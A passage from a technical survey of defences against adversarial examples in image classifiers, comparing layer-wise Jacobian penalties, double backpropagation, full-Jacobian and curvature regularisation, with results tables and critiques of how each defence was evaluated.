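Because the Jacobian penalty protects mainly against tiny corruptions of a training input, a second penalty can be added on how quickly the Jacobian changes. Rifai, Mesnil and colleagues (2011) did this in *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder*, using random sampling to estimate the size of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The Hessian term is meant to extend the protection to larger corruptions.

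### Cleaning images before classifying them

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) first tried a more obvious defence, cleaning the images before classifying them. They used four MNIST classifiers: two fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers each (100 units per layer in one, 200 in the other), a classifier built on a 400-unit autoencoder, and a convolutional network. Their attack made each classifier mislabel at least 99.6% of the altered images.

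Blurring helped somewhat. With a blur kernel five pixels wide, the 100-unit network's error on adversarial images fell from 99.9% to 43.5%, while its error on clean images rose from 1.8% to 2.6%. For this network, a wider blur gave higher error on both adversarial and clean images.

Gu and Rigazio got far better results with an autoencoder with three hidden layers, trained to turn adversarial images back into the originals and leave clean images unchanged. Placed in front of the 100-unit network, it cut the error on adversarial test images to 2.3%. It also worked on adversarial images made against other networks, with errors between 2.2% and 9.2% across all sixteen combinations of training source and target. Even an autoencoder trained with only mild Gaussian noise reduced the error to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

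Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and classifier together, as one network. The average distortion needed to fool the network fell from 0.084 to 0.049 for the 100-unit network and from 0.095 to 0.038 for the convolutional one. The autoencoder had learned to remove noise designed to fool the classifier alone, but it had introduced weaknesses of its own. Gu and Rigazio suggested that this was because its training had not involved the classification task. They concluded that the whole network, up to its output, has to be trained to be insensitive to perturbations.

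### From the ideal penalty to the layer-wise one

The natural objective for this purpose penalises the Jacobian of the output $y$ with respect to the input $x$. With $t$ as the correct label, it is

$$\sum_{x}\Big[\, L(t,y) + \lambda\,\Big\lVert \frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\Big\rVert_F \,\Big]$$

Gu and Rigazio considered this too expensive. Ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient of one number at a time, so a network with ten outputs needs ten backward passes to fill in its Jacobian. Training must then also work out how each weight affects those derivatives, a procedure known as double backpropagation. They used a sum over layers instead:

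$$\sum_{x}\Big[\, L(t,y) + \sum_{j=1}^{H+1}\lambda_j\,\Big\lVert \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}\Big\rVert_F \,\Big]$$

Here $H$ is the number of hidden layers, $h_0$ is the input and $h_{H+1}$ is the output. Each term involves a single layer, so it can use the same kind of formula as the contractive autoencoder. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that minimising this sum does not guarantee the best solution to the original problem and limits the network's capacity. They described it as a greedy but efficient way to pass insensitivity through the layers.

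In a hidden ReLU layer, the slope of each unit is 0 or 1, so the squared norm is the sum of the squared weights into the units that are on. The layer-wise penalty therefore closely resembles weight decay, except that it ignores units that are off for a given image. At least for fully connected layers, the penalty also takes less computation than Nayebi and Ganguli implied when they called it hard to compute for wide layers. Each unit's sum of squared weights is the same for every image in a batch, so the computer needs to calculate it only once per batch.

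### Results on four MNIST networks

Gu and Rigazio trained the same four networks with the layer-wise penalty until their accuracy was close to that of the originals. The attack still fooled all four on 100% of the images, but it had to change the images more.

| Network | Distortion, original | Distortion, autoencoder in front | Distortion, contractive penalty | Clean error, original → contractive |
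|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 | 1.8% → 2.3% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 | 1.6% → 2.0% |
| Autoencoder-based | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 | 2.0% → 2.0% |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 | 0.9% → 1.2% |

The required distortion rose by 8% to 27%. The clean error rose by at most half a percentage point, but the convolutional network made a third more mistakes than before.

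The 100% failure rate is less damning than it sounds, because the attack had no perturbation budget. Gu and Rigazio regarded adversarial examples as unavoidable and asked only how large the smallest one had to be. However, their attack does not find the smallest one for each image. It minimises

$$c\,\lVert r\rVert_2 + L(x+r,\, l)$$

where $r$ is the perturbation, $l$ is the wrong label and $c$ sets how much the size of $r$ counts. Szegedy and colleagues searched for a suitable $c$ for every image. To save time, Gu and Rigazio used one value per network, choosing it to make the total distortion as small as possible while keeping the error rate above 99%. Some images therefore probably received larger changes than they needed.

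Gu and Rigazio's formula for distortion also appears to contain a misprint. It gives the mean squared change per pixel, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(x_i'-x_i)^2$, whereas Szegedy and colleagues take the square root of this quantity. Without the root, a distortion of 0.084 would mean a typical change of about 0.29 per pixel, roughly as strong as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Gu and Rigazio almost certainly took the root as well, because their figures are so similar to the 0.058, 0.065 and 0.086 that Szegedy and colleagues reported for comparable MNIST networks. The 100-unit network's improvement, measured by the typical change per pixel, is 27% if they took the root but only 13% if they did not.

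Even with the square root, the improvement is small in absolute terms. A perturbation that changed every pixel by 0.107 would be less than half the 0.25 allowed in the FGSM tests described earlier.

Simple noise gave much of the same benefit. For the 200-unit network, Gu and Rigazio compared the penalty with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.1) during training:

| Training of the 200-unit network | Clean error | Distortion |
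|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 0.087 |
| Noise on the input | 1.8% | 0.095 |
| Noise on the input and all hidden layers | 2.0% | 0.099 |
| Contractive penalty | 2.0% | 0.102 |
| Contractive penalty and noise on the input | 2.2% | 0.108 |

Adding noise to every layer achieved four-fifths of the penalty's gain at the same clean error. The remaining difference of 0.003 is hard to interpret because Gu and Rigazio gave a single figure per network and did not report how much it varies between training runs. Similar results are unsurprising, since training on very weak input noise is approximately equivalent to penalising the whole-network Jacobian.

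A comparison with heavier weight decay would have been more informative, because the penalty closely resembles it in ReLU networks. Szegedy and colleagues had already found a similar trade-off in linear classifiers. When they increased the weight decay a hundredfold, the distortion needed to fool them rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and the test error rose from 7.4% to 9.4%. Another hundredfold increase raised the distortion to 0.14 and the error to 20%.

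A better attack might also find smaller perturbations. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that the evidence for Deep Contractive Networks comes from tests against attacks based on L-BFGS, and that many stronger attacks have appeared since.

### What small layer norms guarantee

Two linear layers with two units each are enough to test how good an approximation the sum over layers is. Here $\mathrm{diag}(p,q)$ denotes a layer that multiplies its first input by $p$ and its second by $q$. The table compares three pairs of such layers.

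| First layer | Second layer | Sum of the layers' Frobenius norms | Both layers together | Largest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(10, 0.1) | diag(0.1, 10) | 20.0 | diag(1, 1) | 1 |
| diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 1) | 2.8 | diag(1, 1) | 1 |
| diag(10, 0.1) | diag(10, 0.1) | 20.0 | diag(100, 0.01) | 100 |

The first two pairs both compute the identity function, but the layer-wise penalty is seven times larger for the first. Training could greatly reduce the penalty by moving from the first to the second, without changing the network's sensitivity. The first and last pairs have the same penalty, although one magnifies some perturbations a hundredfold and the other magnifies none.

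The largest stretch of the whole network at a given input cannot exceed the product of the layers' norms there. If the norms of $n$ layers add up to $S$, their product is at most $(S/n)^n$, so a small enough sum does rule out a large overall stretch. For two layers with a sum of 20, the limit is 100, which the last pair in the table nearly reaches.

In wide networks, the guarantee given by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms is usually weak. A layer that copies 100 numbers has a Jacobian with 100 entries equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its Frobenius norm is 10. Three such layers leave a perturbation the same size, but the product of their norms only guarantees that it grows by a factor of at most 1,000. The guarantee is also local, because a ReLU that switches on at a nearby input can change the Jacobians.

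How hard an image is to misclassify depends on how sensitive the output scores are relative to the gap between the highest score and the next, so a small Jacobian is not enough by itself. Halving all the scores, for example, halves both their Jacobian and the gap, and every adversarial example remains. The classification loss discourages shrinking the scores too far, but it does not fix their scale.

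In *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, Scarvelis and Solomon (2024) studied a composition of two functions, penalising half the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of their Jacobians. They proved that if both can be any smooth functions, training with this penalty is equivalent to penalising the nuclear norm of the whole Jacobian, which is the sum of its singular values. In the table, half the sum of squares is about 100 for the first pair and exactly 2, the nuclear norm of the identity, for the second. A network that can rebalance its layers therefore need not keep an arrangement like the first pair.

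However, Gu and Rigazio's ideal objective uses the Frobenius norm, which can rank Jacobians differently from the nuclear norm. A Jacobian with singular values 1.5 and 0 has a smaller nuclear norm than one with singular values 1 and 1 (1.5 against 2), but a larger Frobenius norm (1.5 against about 1.41). The two-part penalty therefore favours the first, while the ideal objective favours the second. An attacker who can choose the perturbation's direction would also prefer the first, because it stretches the worst perturbation by 1.5 instead of 1. Scarvelis and Solomon applied their method to image denoising and representation learning, where sensitivity in only a few directions is desirable. Their theorem also doesn't cover the Deep Contractive Network exactly, because Gu and Rigazio did not square the norms and used more than two layers.

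### Contraction in neural ODEs

A stricter requirement, that no layer may magnify any difference, avoids the problem in the last row of the table. In *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025) encouraged something close to this in neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs). Such a network describes how a state $x$ changes over time by $\dot{x} = f(x)$. In practice the computer takes small steps, $x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta f(x_k)$, and each step acts as a layer that adds a small correction to its input.

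The system is contractive with rate $\rho$ if any two starting points approach each other at least exponentially fast:

$$\lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t\rVert \le e^{-\rho t}\,\lVert \hat{x}_0 - x_0\rVert$$

Testing directly for contractivity involves the Jacobian of $f$ at every step. For activation functions whose slope always lies between two positive bounds, Zakwan and colleagues derived a condition on the weights alone and penalised violations of it. The condition requires each unit's connection to itself to be negative and strong enough to outweigh its connections to and from other units.

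The penalty encourages contraction but does not guarantee it, and it applies only to the ODE part of the network. The convolution before that part and the classifying layer after it can still magnify changes. With the chosen settings ($\rho=2$ over a time of 0.1), the definition above requires differences to shrink by only 18%, though the trained networks may contract more.

Zakwan and colleagues trained ten networks of each kind. The table gives their average accuracy, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets for the two attacks.

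| Test images | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, contractive | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, contractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98% | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 45% | 79% | 47% | 72% |
| FGSM, budget 0.03 | 42% | 68% | 13% | 28% |
| PGD, budget 0.03 | 36% | 66% | 11% | 26% |

The penalty greatly improved accuracy on noisy images without reducing accuracy on clean ones, but the baseline was poor. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, the ordinary neural ODE classified 37% of MNIST test images correctly and the contractive one 62%. The plain sigmoid networks of Szegedy and colleagues classified at least 95% correctly at the same noise level. They were tested on training images, which are easier, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The penalty may have corrected a weakness specific to these neural ODEs.

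The attacks were also mild. Their budget of 0.03, about 8/255, is standard for colour photographs but only about an eighth of the 0.25 used in the earlier MNIST tests. Zakwan and colleagues did not state how many PGD steps they used.

To check for masked gradients, the contractive network was also tested on adversarial images made against the ordinary network. Its accuracy on these was 89.3% at the largest budget, compared with 64.9% when PGD attacked it directly. The direct attack should be the more effective of the two if gradients are not masked, and it was. However, this addresses only one of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list, and a stronger attack could still lower the 64.9%.

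### DREG and the choice between layers and whole network

Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, returned to ordinary layered networks with the penalty

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\sum_i \phi'\big(z_i^{(\ell)}\big)^2\,\lVert W_i^{(\ell)}\rVert_2^2$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function at pre-activation $z$, $W_i$ holds the weights into unit $i$, and $n$ is the number of layers. Martnishn presents the combination of layer-wise and slope-weighted regularisation as something earlier work had not directly examined. It is nevertheless the contractive autoencoder's formula averaged over layers, and so nearly the same penalty as in the Deep Contractive Network, with squared norms and equal weights.

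The experiments were much broader than Gu and Rigazio's. Martnishn trained 960 small fully connected networks, covering four activation functions, six regularisation settings (including none), eight datasets and five random seeds. The penalty had the same strength everywhere. Average accuracy was 76.70% with DREG and 76.27% without regularisation, a statistically significant difference. DREG's differences from dropout (76.55%) and spectral normalisation (76.43%), which limits the size of each layer's weight matrix, were not significant. DREG helped most on small training sets. Its largest advantage over the average of the other settings was 1.29 percentage points, on a version of MNIST with 3,500 training images.

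These results suggest that a light layer-wise penalty need not reduce clean accuracy, which was 77.61% with DREG and 77.39% without regularisation. In the 3,500-image MNIST test, Martnishn altered 40% of the labels but not the images. Another dataset consisted of heart recordings with added Gaussian noise. Martnishn ran no adversarial attacks, so the results provide almost no evidence about robustness to them. Martnishn warns against extending the findings to adversarial perturbations without further tests.

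Gu and Rigazio called for a comparison of layer-wise and whole-network penalties, and later results are mixed. In Martnishn's experiments, DREG was 0.34 percentage points more accurate than a penalty on the input gradient of the loss. Martnishn argues that a network can look insensitive from input to output while individual layers amplify and distort what passes through them. The first pair in the table of linear layers does this without harm. It could matter in a nonlinear network, because a change that one layer amplifies tenfold is more likely to push later units onto a different part of their activation functions, where the Jacobian at the original input no longer approximates the network's response well.

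*Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) provides some support for this concern. The 99th-percentile input gradient was nearly four times as large in networks trained with a penalty on the input-to-output Jacobian as in networks trained with a layer-wise derivative penalty. An attacker can exploit such large gradients even if the average gradient is small. But gradient size is indirect evidence of robustness, as the saturated networks showed.

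In the most direct comparison, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, trained fully connected networks on MNIST with several Jacobian penalties, including Scarvelis and Solomon's two-part version. Penalising the Frobenius norm of the whole network's Jacobian made the networks most robust. This weakens the original reason for summing penalties over layers, but does not settle the matter for deeper sums, because the experiments covered a split into two parts and not a penalty on every layer. Walker and colleagues estimated the whole-network norm from a single random combination of the outputs, which takes one extra backward pass instead of one per output.

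## Penalising the input gradient of the whole network

One can penalise the sensitivity of the network's output to its input without constraining each hidden layer. A hidden response can then change a great deal as long as later layers counteract the change, as in the earlier pair of linear layers diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10). Gu and Rigazio considered such a penalty ideal for the Deep Contractive Network but too computationally demanding, although a version of it had existed since 1991.

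### Double backpropagation and input noise

Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, wanted a network that would read new characters more accurately, and had no attacker in mind. They reasoned that a small change in the input should not change the output, so they added a term that depends on the Jacobian to the usual training error. They called the method double backpropagation. In its usual modern form, each training step goes as follows:

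1. A forward pass computes the loss $L$.
2. A backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $g = \nabla_x L$.
3. The program adds $\lambda\lVert g\rVert_2^2$ to the loss.
4. A second backward pass works back through all of these calculations, including the first backward pass, to find how each weight affects the total.

For a network with a single weight $w$, output $wx$ and loss $\frac12(wx-t)^2$, where $t$ is the target, the first backward pass gives the input gradient $g = w(wx-t)$. The penalty is $g^2 = w^2(wx-t)^2$. With $w=3$, $x=1$ and $t=2$, the loss is 0.5 and the penalty is 9. The second backward pass gives the derivative of the penalty with respect to $w$, which is 24, so training reduces the weight.

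In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) reported significant improvements on several architectures and test sets, especially for architectures that already performed very well. Double backpropagation produced smaller weights and kept units in the linear part of their activation functions more of the time. The saturation rule of 1996 pushed units away from the linear part, although it was also meant to make the output less sensitive.

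Training with slightly noisy inputs has nearly the same effect, as Christopher Bishop showed in 1995. For a network with one output $f$, squared error, and independent noise $\eta$ of variance $\sigma^2$ on each input, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\eta)-t)^2\big] \approx (f(x)-t)^2 + \sigma^2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_2^2 + \sigma^2\,(f(x)-t)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ with respect to each input. The last term averages out to zero once the output matches the average target for each input. What remains is the ordinary error plus a penalty on the derivative, with the noise variance as $\lambda$.

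### Why an attack budget corresponds to a gradient penalty

Noise averages over directions, whereas an attacker picks the worst one. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss becomes approximately $L(x) + \delta\cdot g$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the attacker can choose the change to each pixel separately. The best choice for pixel $i$ is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which adds $\epsilon|g_i|$ to the loss. Summing over pixels gives

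$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x)\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best perturbation points along the gradient and adds $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$. In general the increase is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient, meaning the largest value of $\delta\cdot g$ for any $\delta$ of size 1. If the gradient is (3, −4) and the budget is 0.1, for example, the loss rises by 0.7 under an $\ell_\infty$ budget and by 0.5 under an $\ell_2$ budget.

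So adversarial training with a very small budget is approximately gradient regularisation with $\lambda$ equal to the budget. The same derivation gives FGSM, whose perturbation is the maximiser above.

The choice of norm also matters. Double backpropagation penalises the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the input gradient, but the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm determines the damage from an $\ell_\infty$ attack. For a 784-pixel image, a gradient with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1 can have an $\ell_1$ norm anywhere from 1 to 28.

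Later theorists went beyond the approximation. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) cites two upper bounds on the loss under attack that use the dual norm, and a proof that, for one loss function, adversarial training is exactly equivalent to training with a penalty. That penalty depends on the function throughout a neighbourhood of each input, so the gradient at one point is not enough to determine it.

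### The loss gradient and its blind spot

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested double backpropagation with the cross-entropy loss as a defence. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers, and on notMNIST, a set of letters. Among the values of $\lambda$ that kept accuracy on normal validation images at 97% or more of its usual level, they chose the one that gave the highest accuracy on FGSM examples made against other networks.

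Networks trained with the gradient penalty resisted adversarial examples made against other networks. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better against perturbations up to 0.3, the size used in that training, but the gradient penalty generally did better against larger ones. But when the attacker used the penalised network's own gradients, the network seemed vulnerable, and the resulting images fooled the other networks just as well. Resistance to adversarial examples made against other networks is useful only if an attacker cannot access the network itself or a good copy of it.

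The perturbations against the penalised networks looked different. An attack without a distortion limit often made a digit resemble the target digit, and people in a small experiment rated the resulting mistakes as more legitimate.

A penalty on the loss gradient also has a blind spot. If $J$ is the Jacobian of the output scores, $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ the correct answer written as a vector (1 for the right class, 0 for the others), then

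$$\nabla_x L = J^\top (p - y)$$

When the network is confident and correct, $p-y$ is close to zero, so the penalty is too, however large $J$ is. Suppose there are two classes and the correct class scores 4 higher than the other, which gives the wrong class a probability of 0.018. Doubling both scores doubles $J$ but cuts this probability to 0.0003, which makes the loss gradient about 27 times smaller. Every adversarial example still works, because doubling both scores doesn't change which is higher.

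Ross and Doshi-Velez also considered a penalty that replaces $y$ with equal probabilities for all classes. This penalty does not vanish when the network is confident, because $p$ is then far from uniform. They still found that ordinary double backpropagation gave the best robustness.

### Penalising the full Jacobian

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the Frobenius norm of $J$ itself. They justified this with an approximate lower bound on $d^*$, the $\ell_2$ size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network. To first order, the distance to the boundary with another class is the gap between the two scores divided by the rate at which the gap can close. That rate is at most $\sqrt2\,\lVert J\rVert_F$, so

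$$d^* \ge \frac{\text{gap between the correct score and the highest other score}}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert J(x)\rVert_F}$$

The classification loss widens the gap between the scores, while the penalty shrinks the bound's denominator. Doubling all the scores leaves the bound unchanged but increases the Jacobian penalty, so the network cannot reduce this penalty by scaling up its scores, as it can with a loss-gradient penalty.

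Jakubovitz and Giryes applied the penalty only after ordinary training, which gave better clean accuracy than using it from the start. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the class boundaries as flat and steps to the nearest one. The distortion below is the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image, averaged over images.

| Training | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, distortion | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, distortion |
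|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 0.207 | 88.79% | 0.0121 |
| Adversarial | 99.03% | 0.224 | 88.88% | 0.0123 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 0.234 | 88.56% | 0.0143 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 0.342 | 89.16% | 0.0342 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial | 98.00% | 0.363 | 88.49% | 0.0603 |

The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distortion needed to fool the network on CIFAR-10, without reducing accuracy on clean images. It also did best against FGSM. Against an attack that changes one pixel at a time, it did best on CIFAR-10 but worse than the loss-gradient penalty on MNIST.

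The comparison with adversarial training is much less informative, because adversarial training barely helped. Jakubovitz and Giryes mixed perturbed images into the training data, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done. They did not use PGD for adversarial training or to test any of their networks.

They also tried penalising the Jacobian from the input to one of the last hidden layers, but this generally made the networks less robust than penalising the Jacobian of the output did. This is some evidence for leaving the hidden units unconstrained.

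### Estimating the Jacobian from one random direction

Computing one gradient per class is manageable for ten classes but not for ImageNet's thousand. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* therefore uses random combinations of the scores, the shortcut that Walker and colleagues also took. *Likelihood Landscapes* (2020) writes out the formula behind it:

$$\lVert J\rVert_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\lVert v^\top J\rVert_2^2\big]$$

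Here $C$ is the number of classes and $v$ is a random vector of length 1. Suppose two scores have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), so the squared Frobenius norm is 10. A random $v=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ gives $9\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta$, which averages 5, and multiplying by $C=2$ gives 10. An estimate from a single draw can be anywhere from 2 to 18, but training averages over many images. In an MNIST experiment in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, networks trained with one random vector per image had almost the same accuracy and Jacobian size as networks trained with the exact norm.

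An earlier paper, *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), also found that using a random projection did not reduce accuracy. It reports slightly better results from penalising the Jacobian of the scores than from penalising the Jacobian of the probabilities, which is consistent with the blind spot described above.

Scarvelis and Solomon use the noise argument to estimate the penalty another way. They add weak noise to the input, measure how far the output moves, and divide the average squared movement by the noise variance. This takes only forward passes. Walker and colleagues describe a version that uses random directions at right angles to the image, so that the penalty ignores changes that only rescale the image.

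### When the function curves

These methods make it affordable to reduce sensitivity at the training points. Premise 2 also requires the reduction to limit the effect of perturbations as large as those attackers use. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, calculated how far this depends on curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. They approximated the loss near an image by a quadratic function. Let $c$ be the increase in loss that causes a mistake, $g$ the gradient, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the table of second derivatives), which is the curvature in the most curved direction. The smallest perturbation $r^*$ that fools the network then satisfies

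$$\lVert r^*\rVert_2 \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g\rVert_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}}-1\right)$$

with equality when the gradient points in the most curved direction. The table applies the formula in that case, with $c=1$.

| Gradient | Curvature | Smallest perturbation that fools the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 0.28 |

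With no curvature, making the gradient ten times smaller means that a perturbation must be ten times larger to have the same effect. With a curvature of 24, it must be only about 14% larger, and even a gradient of zero would raise the required size only to 0.29.

Jakubovitz and Giryes found something similar in real networks. On clean MNIST images, their penalty cut the average Jacobian norm from 0.14 to 0.03. On images altered by DeepFool, the penalised network's norm was 0.055, 75% higher than on the clean ones. In the adversarially trained network, the difference was only about 1%. DeepFool had changed the images more when attacking the penalised network, which may explain part of this contrast.

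### Curvature regularisation

Adversarial training seems to reduce the curvature of the loss even though it doesn't explicitly penalise it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues briefly fine-tuned an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, and the curvature of the loss around test images fell sharply. Before fine-tuning, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. FGSM was weaker because it takes one large step, which often misses when the loss surface is curved. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, so the simpler attack was now almost as effective as the more elaborate one.

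To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they penalised curvature directly. Their method, CURE, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short step away:

$$\big\lVert \nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

They chose $z$ to point in the direction of the FGSM perturbation, where curvature tends to be high, and gradually raised the step length $h$ to 1.5. The step has to be finite because a ReLU network's scores are exactly linear between the points where units switch on or off. Their second derivatives at a single image are therefore zero, even if the slope changes nearby.

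On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, CURE raised the accuracy of a wide residual network under 20-step PGD from 0% to 41.4%, while adversarial training reached 45.8%. On a smaller network, CURE reached 36.3% and adversarial training 43.7%. The penalty takes two backward passes per step, compared with around ten for a strong attack, and was applied for only 20 epochs to a network that had already been trained normally.

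Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for masked gradients. PGD with 100 steps lowered the wide network's accuracy only slightly, to 41.1%. A gradient-free attack was less successful, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. Both results are expected if the gradients are informative.

This is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, since their argument concerned steep linear functions. A loss with low curvature is safe only if its slope is also small. CURE does not penalise the slope directly, but the ordinary training loss may help to keep it small.

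### Local linearity regularisation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured linearity over the whole perturbation budget instead of along one short step. Their measure is the largest error that the linear prediction makes anywhere in the budget:

$$\gamma(\epsilon,x) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

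By the definition of $\gamma$, a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget $\epsilon$ changes the loss by at most $|\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon,x)$. Unlike the Taylor argument, this bound holds for any budget. Local linearity regularisation penalises both terms, so it discourages both steep slopes and curvature. However, finding $\gamma$ requires a search over perturbations, as adversarial training does.

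The search can be much shorter, though. When Qin and colleagues ran adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with only one or two PGD steps, $\gamma$ was around 10 and the networks had 0% accuracy under their strongest attack. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy rose to about 46%. The networks trained with short searches had apparently learned to curve the loss surface so that weak attacks failed. Penalising $\gamma$ discourages this, and two steps of search were then enough to reach 44.5% accuracy, even without the slope term.

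On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the method used two search steps and adversarial training used 30. This cut training time from 36 hours to 7 on the same 128 processors. The method reached 47.0% robust accuracy and 72.7% clean accuracy, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training. However, Qin and colleagues tested only 1,000 images and did not run their strongest attack on ImageNet because it took too much computation.

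That attack matters, because it tries every wrong class in turn and changed the ranking on CIFAR-10. Under a weaker attack, adversarial training was slightly ahead, at 55.26% against 54.95%. Under the strongest, it fell to 49.79% and local linearity regularisation only to 52.81%. CURE reached 45.51% in the same architecture. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the developers' own CIFAR-10 networks, which differ in architecture:

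| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy reported earlier | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| Local linearity penalty | 86.3% | 52.8% | 52.8% |

None of these defences collapsed as the saturated networks had. CURE lost about as much as adversarial training did. AutoAttack lowered the results of all 49 non-random networks except the one trained for local linearity. Four other CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison still did better than that network, the best with 59.5%.

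A network that behaves well under perturbations within one budget may not do so under larger ones. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares two networks adversarially trained with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Under PGD with a budget of 0.1, their average losses rose almost identically and ended only 0.052 apart, but at a budget of 0.2 their robust accuracies differed by nearly 60 percentage points. Likewise, when Qin and colleagues increased their ImageNet budget to 16/255, robust accuracy with local linearity regularisation was only 6.1%, about the same as with adversarial training, and clean accuracy fell to 51.2%.

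### Has the gradient penalty caught up?

The plain gradient penalty needs no search, so it would be the more attractive method if it worked as well. Finlay (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, replaced double backpropagation with a finite-difference estimate, trained robust ImageNet networks in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, and called the results competitive with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, disputed that any earlier gradient penalty had been competitive on ImageNet, but obtained much better results themselves.

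They penalised the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient, which is the norm the dual-norm derivation gives for an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Relative to the classification loss, the penalty's weight was 1.5 times the value given by the first-order formula for a budget of 4/255. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, starting from ordinary pre-trained weights. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for three budgets and the training time per batch on the same hardware.

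| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial (three PGD steps) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty therefore achieves 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at the standard perturbation budget, in 63% of the computing time. It nearly matches adversarial training at smaller budgets, although adversarial training aimed at those budgets might have done better. Both methods lower clean accuracy by six or seven points. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about another 1.5 points.

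This success depended on smooth activation functions. The same penalty gave a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, 30.00% robust accuracy with a smooth activation but only 6.82% with ReLUs. This difference may explain some of the earlier disappointing results.

The penalised network shows little sign of gradient masking. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks made almost no difference, and accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew. The network's accuracy was 63.6% on PGD examples made against the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% when PGD attacked it directly.

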